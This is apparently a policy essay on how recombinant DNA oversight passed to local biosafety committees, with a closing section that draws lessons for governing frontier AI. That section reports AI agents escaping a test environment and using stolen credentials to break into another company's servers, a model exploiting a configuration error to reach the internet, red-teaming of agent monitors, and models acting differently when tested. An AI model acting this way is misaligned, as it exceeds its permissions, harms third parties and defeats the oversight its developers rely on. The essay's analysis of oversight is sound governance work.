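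The problem continued after the 1980s. At NIH's 2001 conference on local committees, Louis Kirchhoff, a physician at the University of Iowa, said it was hard to get investigators to report their activities fully. He thought scientists complied less well with the recombinant DNA rules than with those on radioactive materials. One likely reason is that a university can track radioactive material when a laboratory orders it, but a biologist can make a new recombinant bacterium from materials already in the freezer.

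*The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), an investigation by the science magazine Undark, described surveys that researchers sent to hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. In the 2010 survey, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for making sure the relevant experiments reached the committee.

### The elm trees at Montana State University

Scientists at Montana State University had been doing recombinant DNA research for several years when the university officially set up a committee in December 1986. According to GAO, the administration and some researchers had been in no hurry to create one. The committee's chairman wrote to every department to ask about relevant projects. Gary Strobel, who held the university's only endowed research chair, did not reply.

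The chairman then answered GAO's questionnaire, which went out in May 1987. He said he did not expect his committee to review any releases in the next two years.

In June, Strobel asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) what review he needed for an experiment on Dutch elm disease. An official told him he needed the agency's approval before starting. He applied for a permit on June 15 and went ahead three days later, putting an altered bacterium into 14 elm trees on campus.

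On July 13 Strobel asked the local committee to review the project. He had not waited for its approval either before starting. The chairman replied on July 28 and explained the rules. The committee held an emergency meeting on August 12, nearly eight weeks after the experiment began, then produced a report on the risk and held a hearing. It also came out that Strobel had done similar experiments in four states, beginning as early as 1983. He destroyed the trees on September 1, and the university's president reprimanded him the next day.

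Strobel at first told newspapers that he had committed "civil disobedience", because he did not want the review to interfere with his field-testing schedule. He later said he had acted in haste and been wrong. He also said he did not spend much time reading the *Federal Register*. The committee rejected ignorance as an explanation, and EPA had told him about its own requirement before he began.

The committee and an industry trade association wanted strict sanctions, but EPA told Strobel only that any future application would need a cosponsor and the local committee's prior review. An EPA assistant administrator admitted that this was mild but said that nothing else could be done.

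Critics used Strobel's case against the NIH Guidelines, but he probably had not broken them. The committee concluded that the Guidelines likely did not apply, because it did not believe his strain contained recombinant DNA. EPA's rules for genetically engineered microbial pesticides covered the release instead.

The case is still good evidence of how little a committee might know. The committee could not decide whether the Guidelines applied until it had the details, which it got only when Strobel chose to write. The chairman had answered GAO sincerely but incorrectly, so the similar answers from the 16 other universities are less reassuring.

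The light penalties disappointed the chairman. He argued that if researchers could skip review whenever the risk was low, each would be deciding which experiments needed it. He also had trouble getting information. Four federal agencies had an interest in the case. He asked EPA to put him on its mailing list for changes to the regulations and learned that it did not have one.

### Inspections, penalties and reports to NIH

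An inspection lets a committee check a laboratory without relying on the investigator's word. GAO asked the chairs which methods their committees had used in the previous two years to get researchers to comply with the Guidelines.

| Method used in the previous 24 months | Public sector | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory inspections | 61% | 82% |
| Periodic status reports from investigators | 55% | 67% |
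| Reporting violations to an authority within the institution | 10% | 24% |
| Suspending the committee's approval | 5% | 5% |
| Reporting violations to ORDA, NIH's staff office | 4% | 4% |

Someone else may have inspected the laboratories that the committees did not. At 34 percent of public-sector institutions, a health and safety office was mainly responsible for periodic laboratory reviews. At 11 percent, the investigators were mainly responsible for reviewing their own laboratories, and at 9 percent nobody was.

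About 30 of the nearly 250 committees that answered had reported violations within their own institutions, but only about 10 had reported any to ORDA. The others may not have broken the reporting rule, because it covered only "significant" violations and let institutions decide which violations were significant.

Twenty-two public-sector chairs, or 11 percent, believed that their institutions followed the Guidelines voluntarily, although compliance was compulsory for all of them. NIH's records on the committees also had gaps, because a third of public-sector institutions did not make the annual updates to their committee's file that the Guidelines required.

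NIH could impose strong penalties. In a December 2004 memorandum, *Recombinant DNA Research and Institutional Biosafety Committees*, the head of the NIH office that by then administered the Guidelines reminded every institution with NIH funding that compliance was mandatory (Patterson, 2004). NIH could cut off an institution's funding for this research. It could also require the institution to get NIH's prior approval for any or all recombinant DNA projects, which would take back the authority NIH had delegated. The memorandum announced visits to selected institutions in the coming year to check on their committees and teach them the rules.

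Undark reported that soon after Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, joined Virginia Tech's committee in 2007, NIH decided that the committee was not working properly and made its members review all the relevant research on campus again. Adelman, who later became chairman, said investigators had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping" and took some time to adapt.

NIH had corrected the committee without cutting off the university's money, but Adelman had the unpleasant job of telling senior researchers that their work fell short of the required standard. Some of these conversations became confrontational, and he was seeking tenure at the time, for which he needed the approval of senior professors. The experience convinced him that committees could work well if they had a committed chair and strong support from the university.

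NIH did not routinely look for such problems. Jessica Tucker, a senior official in its science policy office, told Undark that NIH did not audit committees because that was not its role as a funder. It worked with institutions on problems as they arose. Its staff also received thousands of emails a year with questions about the rules, which often led to discussions of committees' difficulties. This approach helps committees that know they have a problem but is less likely to reach those that have stopped meeting.

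### Companies and private committees

NIH knew least about companies. GAO combined three sets of data and estimated that the 64 companies that had registered a committee in 1987 were about half of those doing recombinant DNA research. The rest had not told NIH who, if anyone, reviewed their experiments.

The registered companies did better than universities on several measures. Seventy-three percent of their committees had adopted emergency plans for laboratory accidents, against 41 percent in the public sector. Two-thirds had a program to monitor the health of people working with recombinant DNA, against 30 percent. Half had containment rules stricter than NIH's, against 20 percent. The company figures cover only registered companies, and NIH had no authority to question the rest.

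Universities could not opt out in this way. An institution that receives any federal funding for recombinant DNA research has to follow the Guidelines in all such research, including projects that other sponsors pay for (Caruso, Myatt and Bierer, 2020, *Innovation in biosafety oversight*).

A few cities extended the rules to private companies. Boston and Cambridge require a permit for recombinant DNA work, regardless of who funds it. Permit holders must have a committee, allow inspections, report every incident to the city and file an annual report. In Boston, any research at the two highest containment levels also needs approval from an independent committee that the city's public health commission convenes.

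An official at Boston University told Undark that the local rules sometimes delayed research and did not necessarily make anyone safer. A commission official replied that the commission's laboratory inspections gave an assurance that federal oversight alone could not provide. Neither official gave figures. The cities got information that NIH lacked, and many biotechnology companies have continued to move into both cities, so they must have found the rules tolerable.

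The number of committees grew from 312 in 1987 to about 450 in 2001 and, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), has since reached the thousands. Much of the recent growth came from clinics that needed a committee to approve gene therapy trials and paid an outside company to run it. By 2022 three companies ran more than 1,000 committees. One charged about $6,000 a year and paid members about $150 a meeting. Another, Advarra, used a core group of experts who served on hundreds of committees, added local residents as community members, and aimed to review each proposal within six business days.

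Critics thought that a company with a reputation for refusing proposals might lose customers. Advarra's head of biosafety answered that the company's pay did not depend on the decision, and that rubber-stamping would ruin its reputation. A different worry had come up at NIH's 2001 conference, that judging containment requires direct, detailed knowledge of the research site. Someone who sits on hundreds of committees will know the rules well but can hardly have that knowledge of every site.

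### How much the gaps mattered

The gaps in reporting would matter little if the unreported experiments were safe, and the safety record suggests they were. GAO found that committees had generally complied with the Guidelines and noted that people considered the field's safety record "exemplary". More than 80 percent of chairs at both universities and companies thought their committees spent about the right amount of time on recombinant DNA research. Fourteen years later NIH wrote that many of the feared consequences had "never materialized". Scientists had done a vast amount of exempted work with no demonstrated harm. If a biologist in an ordinary laboratory forgot to report a harmless clone, a review would probably have changed nothing.

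GAO's finding of general compliance needs some care because it rested largely on the chairs' own accounts, and fewer than half of public-sector committees had adopted emergency plans, which GAO counted as compulsory. The good record of exempt research is no evidence of how well the committees worked, because they did not have to review that research.

The safety record is a weaker defense for research on dangerous microbes. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the federal government put billions of dollars into preparing for bioterrorism, and the number of laboratories working with dangerous pathogens grew rapidly. Federal law provided another safeguard besides local committees. It required background checks and special laboratories for work with certain pathogens and toxins, and two other agencies enforced it. But a committee that failed to notice an experiment, or never met to discuss it,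 could no longer count on the organism being harmless.

### Requests for the minutes

Edward Hammond ran a group that monitored biological weapons research. In January 2004 he began faxing committees to ask for the minutes of their last two meetings, according to a 2005 news report reposted by GMWatch, a site critical of genetic engineering. He wrote to 390 committees in all.

Hammond told Undark that many universities refused and that some did not seem to have a working committee. He recalled that Utah State University, a center of research on potential biological weapons, had no record of its committee ever meeting. Hammond was an activist describing events from nearly two decades earlier. Biosafety professionals complained about his manner, but some conceded that he had found real problems. David Gillum, a former president of the biosafety professionals' association, said that much of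 what Hammond said made sense.

The December 2004 memorandum went out eleven months after the first faxes. It gave the growth of biodefense research as its reason and did not mention Hammond, so it is uncertain whether he helped prompt it.

A university may refuse to share a committee's minutes only because its lawyers are nervous, so a refusal does not show that the committee is failing to review research. Undark's test is useful because its reporter saw some committees at work. In October 2021 the magazine asked eight institutions in the New York City area for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks none had sent minutes. Four eventually sent them and invited the magazine to a meeting, and a fifth had its minutes ready after nearly five months. One committee never answered.

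The reporter observed three meetings and found the discussions brisk. At New York Medical College, members debated whether a study needed the lowest containment level or the next one up. At Columbia University, an outside member with experience of clinical research asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study the SARS and MERS coronaviruses had adequate procedures for keeping them apart. NIH had hoped outsiders would raise such questions, although most local residents don't have experience of clinical research. The institutions that let the reporter attend may have been the ones with the best committees.

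Biosafety officers had reasons to be cautious about releasing minutes. Researchers had received threats, and details such as a laboratory's location could help someone steal a pathogen. Companies also had trade secrets to protect. However, NIH let institutions black out sensitive passages, and Boston University had put all its minutes on its website while running one of the country's few laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens.

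Outside members were not a good substitute for published minutes. In 1987, 54 percent of the committee chairs GAO surveyed did not consider outside members a valuable way to tell the community about the research.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thought the problem was that each institution judged its own research under a program that nobody monitored or enforced. He wanted binding regulations and an independent federal agency. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, replied that a weak committee could cause an institution so much trouble that few would tolerate one. In her experience, weak programs were rare. Ebright said his own university's committee, on which he had served for 20 years, worked well, so he and Johnson may have disagreed less about the typical committee than about how to find the bad ones.

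### Publication from 2025 and the proposed new policy

In March 2025 NIH announced that institutions would have to publish the minutes of every biosafety committee meeting held on or after June 1, 2025. Institutions must post the minutes as soon as the committee has approved them and made any permitted redactions. NIH also began publishing the names and roles of all committee members. People still have to request the minutes of earlier meetings.

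Virginia Tech's *Meeting Minutes Archive* now includes the minutes of the committee that NIH once ordered to redo its reviews. Publishing minutes makes it much easier to spot a committee that never meets; Hammond needed hundreds of faxes to do this. Minutes do not reveal experiments that nobody reported to the committee, however, and the public may not take much interest in them. Minutes from Northwestern University (2025) record a meeting of about 90 minutes that September. The university posted a public notice, but nobody commented or asked to attend.

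That same month NIH (2025) began a broader revision of its biosafety rules. It held six regional listening sessions, received more than 200 comments, and published a draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) on August 19, 2026. The policy would replace the Guidelines. It would cover research with natural pathogens and some toxins as well as genetically modified organisms, but would drop modified plants. NIH (2026) compared the main changes with the existing rules, and the table below lists the changes that affect who learns what.

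| Subject | Existing rules | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The institution registers its committee and updates the membership every year | The institution gives a written assurance of compliance, which NIH must approve at least every four years |
| Incidents | Reports to NIH within 30 days, or immediately for certain exposures | Notice of listed incidents within 24 hours, with a full report within 30 days |
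| Public access to incident reports | On request, under freedom of information law | On the institution's website |
| Minutes | On the institution's website, in any format | On the institution's website for at least five years, in a required format |
| Approval by one member or a small group | Not allowed | Allowed for listed kinds of lower-risk research |

The draft would address the old uncertainty about which violations are "significant" by requiring institutions to report any failure to obtain the committee's approval, at every containment level. A committee would still learn of unapproved work only if investigators came forward or someone caught them, but it could no longer decide to keep the matter within the institution.

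Publishing every incident report might make laboratories reluctant to admit mistakes. Campus safety officers told NIH (2026) that anonymous reporting would encourage people to come forward. The draft partly follows this advice. It would create a national center to collect confidential reports of near-misses, and NIH would not use these reports to punish anyone unless an organism had escaped into the environment or infected a laboratory worker.

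Committees had long approved research without their full membership, and the new rule would permit this for lower-risk work. In 1987 GAO found chairs deciding proposals alone, and the surveys of 2002 to 2010 found many committees bypassing the full membership, in violation of NIH's requirements. Under the draft, whoever approved the research would have to tell the committee, and the published minutes would include the decision.

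The draft would also change which research is exempt from review. It would require approval for work with genetically modified microbes from the lowest risk group, though a single committee member could give it. Some work with *E. coli* K-12, exempt since 1981, might therefore return to local review, depending largely on how NIH applied another condition, that the research must pose a "known or potential risk to human health".

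NIH would still decide first whether scientists could use less containment than normal for the two most dangerous groups of microbes. Once it had approved a particular reduction, local committees could allow it in later experiments. A separate federal policy, described on NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, prohibits "dangerous gain-of-function research," so neither NIH nor a local committee can approve it.

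NIH's duties in the draft include approving assurances, responding to incident reports and publishing an annual summary of incidents, but not routinely auditing committees. Institutions would have to monitor their own approved research, and those with the highest-risk laboratories would need a biological safety officer to inspect the labs. This could be expensive, and the campus safety officers warned that smaller institutions would find the broader rules harder to adopt because they had fewer resources.

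NIH planned to issue the final policy in the fall of 2026, after comments closed on October 19, according to its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026). The policy would take effect six months after publication, and the existing Guidelines would apply until then.

Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter control of pathogen research, had asked NIH (2026) to make the rules universal and put them into law. The draft does neither. It would cover all relevant biomedical research at any institution with NIH funding, regardless of who paid for the project, but would only encourage other institutions to comply. A company without NIH funding could still choose whether to have a committee, unless another authority required one.

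## What the transfer implies for the oversight of AI

In 1976 NIH decided which recombinant DNA experiments could go ahead, and over the next six years it handed most of those decisions to local biosafety committees. Oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, began with the developers instead. American developers write most of their own safety rules and judge whether they have followed them, and the government is now working out how much of this outsiders should do.

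The order in which NIH acted is therefore a poor guide to what should happen next in AI. NIH's reasons for delegating are more useful, since one can ask whether they also apply to AI companies. At the end of 2026, most apply weakly or not at all.

### Who decides now

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met the Trump administration's AI task force and set dates for carrying out a safety accord they had already signed. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, each company has until December 31 to set up its own safety team and bring in an outside auditor. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for controlling their models, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor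 report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The closest precedent for AI oversight is the voluntary scheme that NIH set up for companies in January 1980. NIH could not enforce it because the companies paid for their own experiments. AI developers also mostly pay for their own research.

An executive order of June 2026 has the same limitation. It lets companies give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the agencies gained no authority to approve or block a release.

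Three proposals in Congress would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main powers of the government |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
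| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Would have to approve each advanced model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Would set safety standards, and could block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues thought MONITOR would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If so, companies may already be giving officials more say than the June order requires.

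For now, the companies make the formal decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

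This arrangement formally resembles the one at NIH in 1976, when the RAC advised the Director, who made the decisions, except that the Director was a public official who held hearings, published his reasons and had no product to sell.

### Estimates of the hazard

Experts had become much less worried about *E. coli* K-12 before NIH first relaxed its rules. AI developers, by contrast, have been raising their own estimates of risk. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described growing risks and said that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. By November, EconoTimes was reporting that two versions of GPT-6.2 were rated Critical for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company releases a High model, and during development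 as well for a Critical one.

NIH's chain of events from escape to harm was hypothetical in 1976, but AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have already escaped. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents got out of a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). California has since sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from testing.

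These ratings describe what a model can do, not how likely it is to do harm. A company could build a more capable model and still reduce the overall risk if its safeguards improved faster. But it would need evidence about the safeguards to show this, and that evidence matters more as the rating rises.

Regulators of recombinant DNA also had the advantage that K-12 was the same organism in 1981 as in 1976, so each year of experience with it counted toward the next decision. AI companies replace their best models every few months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) lists this as a difficulty, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability. Two years of safe use of one model may therefore be weak evidence that its successor is safe. An exemption like the one for K-12 would be easier to defend for an older model that many people had used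 and tested, provided nobody connected it to new tools that changed what it could do.

The same OpenAI document says developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas by December 1978 NIH had begun to shift it toward whoever wanted special precautions.

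### Standards a committee could apply

From 1976, every laboratory under the Guidelines used the same four levels of physical containment. Biological containment also had a numerical survival test for EK2 hosts. Scientists argued about which level an experiment needed, but they agreed on what a P3 laboratory was. NIH's case for ending registration in November 1980 depended on that agreement, because NIH assumed that a local committee could look up the right level for itself.

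AI companies have no common scale of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what the companies' policies share, such as commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before safeguards are ready. It also notes that each policy is unique. OpenAI describes the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as a goal, and says its current guidelines are at an early stage.

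Some of OpenAI's procedures are specific. It trains research models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out of their isolated environments. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An auditor could check that figure, but it measures how quickly the company reacts, whereas the EK2 test measured how often the organism survived. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI did not claim its environments were impossible to breach. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet.

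The "minimum internal standards" due in January may be similar across the six companies, or each company may write its own. If they differ, an auditor can tell whether a company kept its promises but not whether the promises were strict enough. An AI company's committee may also be interpreting standards that its own colleagues wrote and can change, whereas local biosafety committees interpreted a text that somebody else had written.

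*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects to voluntary commitments mainly because the laboratories themselves define safety, evaluate whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. It ranks the institutional design of these commitments below that of the EU's AI law and the US system for medical AI. The paper dates from April 2026, and its complaint that nobody outside the companies verifies their reports is already partly out of date.

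### Who the reviewers answer to

Universities appointed their own biosafety committees, but since 1978 at least two members have had to come from outside the university. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, consists of OpenAI leaders.

In November 2026, OpenAI also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with four outside research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff will examine its safety work from the inside. Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether training encourages this.

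That is far more time and expertise than most outside members brought to a biosafety committee. But an outside member could vote on the proposals that came to a meeting, whereas the assessors can report what they find and OpenAI's leadership decides what to do about it. Apollo itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programs may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

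Critics say the access is also narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, fairly concludes that the partners are credible and the investigations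 valuable, but that the program falls short of the pledge.

Apollo's agreement allows it to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a term better than anything in the original biosafety rules. Without that right, outsiders can reassure the public merely by being present, which some biosafety chairs seem to have wanted from the outsiders on their committees.

The position of the company's own staff is harder to judge. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

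The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to their letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that the company's statements about the case had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. ABC News reported that OpenAI gave no more specific reasons, so an outsider cannot tell which account is right.

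Under either account, the company decided what its safety staff could tell an outside evaluator, and it could fire them for misjudging what was allowed. University committees had a milder version of this problem. When Zach Adelman had to criticize senior colleagues' work at Virginia Tech, it helped somewhat that the order to redo the reviews came from NIH. An AI safety reviewer in the same position would benefit from a regulator that could order reviews redone.

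### What outsiders can see

NIH knew least about private companies, and what the federal government knows about AI development also depends heavily on what companies choose to show it. California now requires the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. Regulators learn from these disclosures what a company says it does, much as NIH learned from its registration file who sat on a committee.

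A company may not have a complete view of its own work either. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test, in the summer of 2026, of the system OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents. The two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organizations, found several new weaknesses. By November, OpenAI said its monitors tracked all activity by its frontier research models.

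Biosafety committees missed experiments when a scientist did not report them, as with the elm trees in Montana. At an AI company, even the people in charge of a project may not know everything their AI agents have done, so honest reporting by staff is not enough. But software can keep a complete log of its actions. If companies kept such logs reliably, a central body could in principle see much more than ORDA learned from a two-page memorandum.

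A biologist in 1978 needed permission before joining the first piece of DNA, but outsiders have often tested AI models just before public release, when the company has finished training the model and may have used it internally for months. Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, and that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

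Laws that focus on release can leave the same gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European rules, covers released models but internal use only in some cases. Of the three proposals in Congress, SAFE addresses this gap most directly, because government evaluators would test a model before employees could use it.

Companies also have discretion over what they report. OpenAI's employees can flag a safety incident for possible publication, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. For decades, universities had similar discretion over which violations were "significant" enough to report to NIH. The original version of the FRONTIER Act would have required AI developers to report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

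### Decisions to keep at the center

Even after 1980, NIH still had to approve a few kinds of experiment because they involved a known hazard, were too new for existing rules, or would have effects outside the laboratory. For the same reasons, candidates for central approval in AI include models that could carry out serious cyberattacks, models trained on data about dangerous pathogens, and AI systems that do AI research with little human involvement. OpenAI already uses its High and Critical ratings to require extra safeguards for some of these models, but its leadership makes the final decision.

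SAFE comes closest to reserving a class of research as NIH did. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues thought these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

Central review would also be easier to staff than it was for NIH because there are fewer organizations to oversee. By 1987 there were 312 registered biosafety committees, while Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, spoke of a "handful" of companies at the frontier of AI. A regulator could plausibly examine each of their major releases, but approving every training run and every change to one would recreate the delays that made molecular biologists impatient in 1977. OpenAI already says that its own demands for stronger evidence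 slow its releases, so pressure to relax those demands is likely.

Reserving a decision for a central agency does not guarantee that the agency will decide well. NIH kept control of deliberate releases, then lost in court over the frost experiment, which it had reviewed without written standards or enough ecologists. A licensing system like MONITOR's could have the same problem if the regulator had to approve models before it had standards for them or staff who understood them.

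A regulator would also need a way to change its rules, which NIH lacked until December 1978. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues considered its biggest problem, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately. The amendment procedure NIH eventually adopted would be worth copying because it allowed NIH to change one rule at a time. AI policy seems to be moving toward more outside approval, and a regulator could use the same procedure to require it for one class of models before considering the next.

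### Published comparisons

Several writers have used recombinant DNA or its committees as a model for AI, and they draw different lessons from it.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses Asilomar to argue that strict controls need not stop progress. Scientists paused, assessed the risks and agreed on graded containment, and decades of productive research followed without a documented public health incident. The claim about progress is persuasive, since Walters estimated that the precautions delayed research by two or three years at most. The safety record is weaker evidence for controls, because most of the research was exempt from them after 1981. It also does not show that a more dangerous technology would do as well under the same system.

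Others have used the local committee itself as a model. In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, Jordan (2019), a scholar of public administration, drew on biosafety committees and on the boards that protect human and animal research subjects. According to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), measures that China adopted in 2026 require institutional ethics committees and graded review for AI, alongside legal prohibitions and a national classification of risks. In outline, this is close to the American system of 1982, in which local committees reviewed most work under rules that NIH wrote.

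Local review has advantages for AI. The people who train a model know its quirks and can act within hours, and a company can show them secrets it would hesitate to send to an agency. Apollo's point about procedures also supports having reviewers on site, though Apollo was arguing that those reviewers should be outsiders.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) makes the most direct argument against copying NIH. It proposes controls on biological data that could teach AI models to design pathogens, and calls complete self-regulation "likely inappropriate" for that risk. It notes that NIH handed much of its oversight to local bodies and that the Guidelines apply only to institutions with NIH funding. It calls for rules that leave little room for local judgment, so that similar cases are treated the same way.

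The RAC used nearly the same argument in 1976 to keep containment decisions at NIH. The argument is strong where one careless institution can undo everyone else's caution, as when it releases a dataset that anyone can then copy. But along with its complaints about leniency, the paper says that existing committees controlling access to data can take months, make decisions that seem arbitrary and offer little chance of appeal. Moving such decisions to a central body would make them more consistent, but not necessarily faster or fairer.

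It made sense for two members of a local biosafety committee to represent the surrounding community, because an accident in a university laboratory would most likely have harmed its staff and neighbors first. But the July escape harmed a different company, which OpenAI's agents reached over the internet. It is hard to say who an AI developer's neighbors are, or how two outside members could represent them.

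### OpenAI's committee and GAO's questions

In 1987 GAO asked biosafety committees who their members were, how they reached decisions, and what they did when something went wrong. The same questions apply to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The 1987 figures in this table are for universities and other public-sector institutions.

| Question | Biosafety committees in 1987 | OpenAI's group in 2026 |
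|---|---|---|
| Does it have outside members? | 93% had the required two | No, its members are OpenAI leaders |
| Who decides? | Full meetings decided most proposals at 48%; the chair alone did at 20% | The group recommends and OpenAI's leadership decides |
| Does it stop or change proposals? | 93% rarely or never refused; 73% required changes at least sometimes | OpenAI has held models back, including GPT-6.1 Astra |
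| Is it ready for an accident? | 41% had adopted emergency plans | OpenAI's systems can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds |
| Does it report problems outside? | 4% had reported a violation to NIH's staff office in two years | It settles disagreements about publishing incidents |

OpenAI does well on emergencies. Its record of holding models back is better evidence of serious review than a biosafety committee's low refusal rate was of weak review, because delaying a major product costs a company money and no law required OpenAI to do it. An auditor would still want to know whether the group recommended the delay or the leadership decided on it for other reasons, and whether the leadership has ever released a model the group wanted to hold back.

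The group's membership would not meet the minimum standard that NIH set in 1978. GAO's survey gives some reason to care about this, although the numbers are tiny. The only committees that had rejected a release of engineered organisms were in the public sector, not at companies. An AI developer's committee is in much the same position as the company committees, since it reviews products in which its employer has invested heavily.

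GAO also asked committee chairs how likely research was to take place without prior review. OpenAI's leaders would have to answer that question about AI agents as well as people. Even a confident and sincere answer could be wrong, as the Montana State chairman's was when he told GAO that he expected no releases.

The outside auditors whom the six companies have promised to hire could go beyond a questionnaire and ask for attendance records, the group's recommendations and leadership's responses, and the time members spent on each model. They could also run the test that GAO did not, by giving independent experts a sample of the group's past cases without its conclusions and counting how often the experts decided differently.
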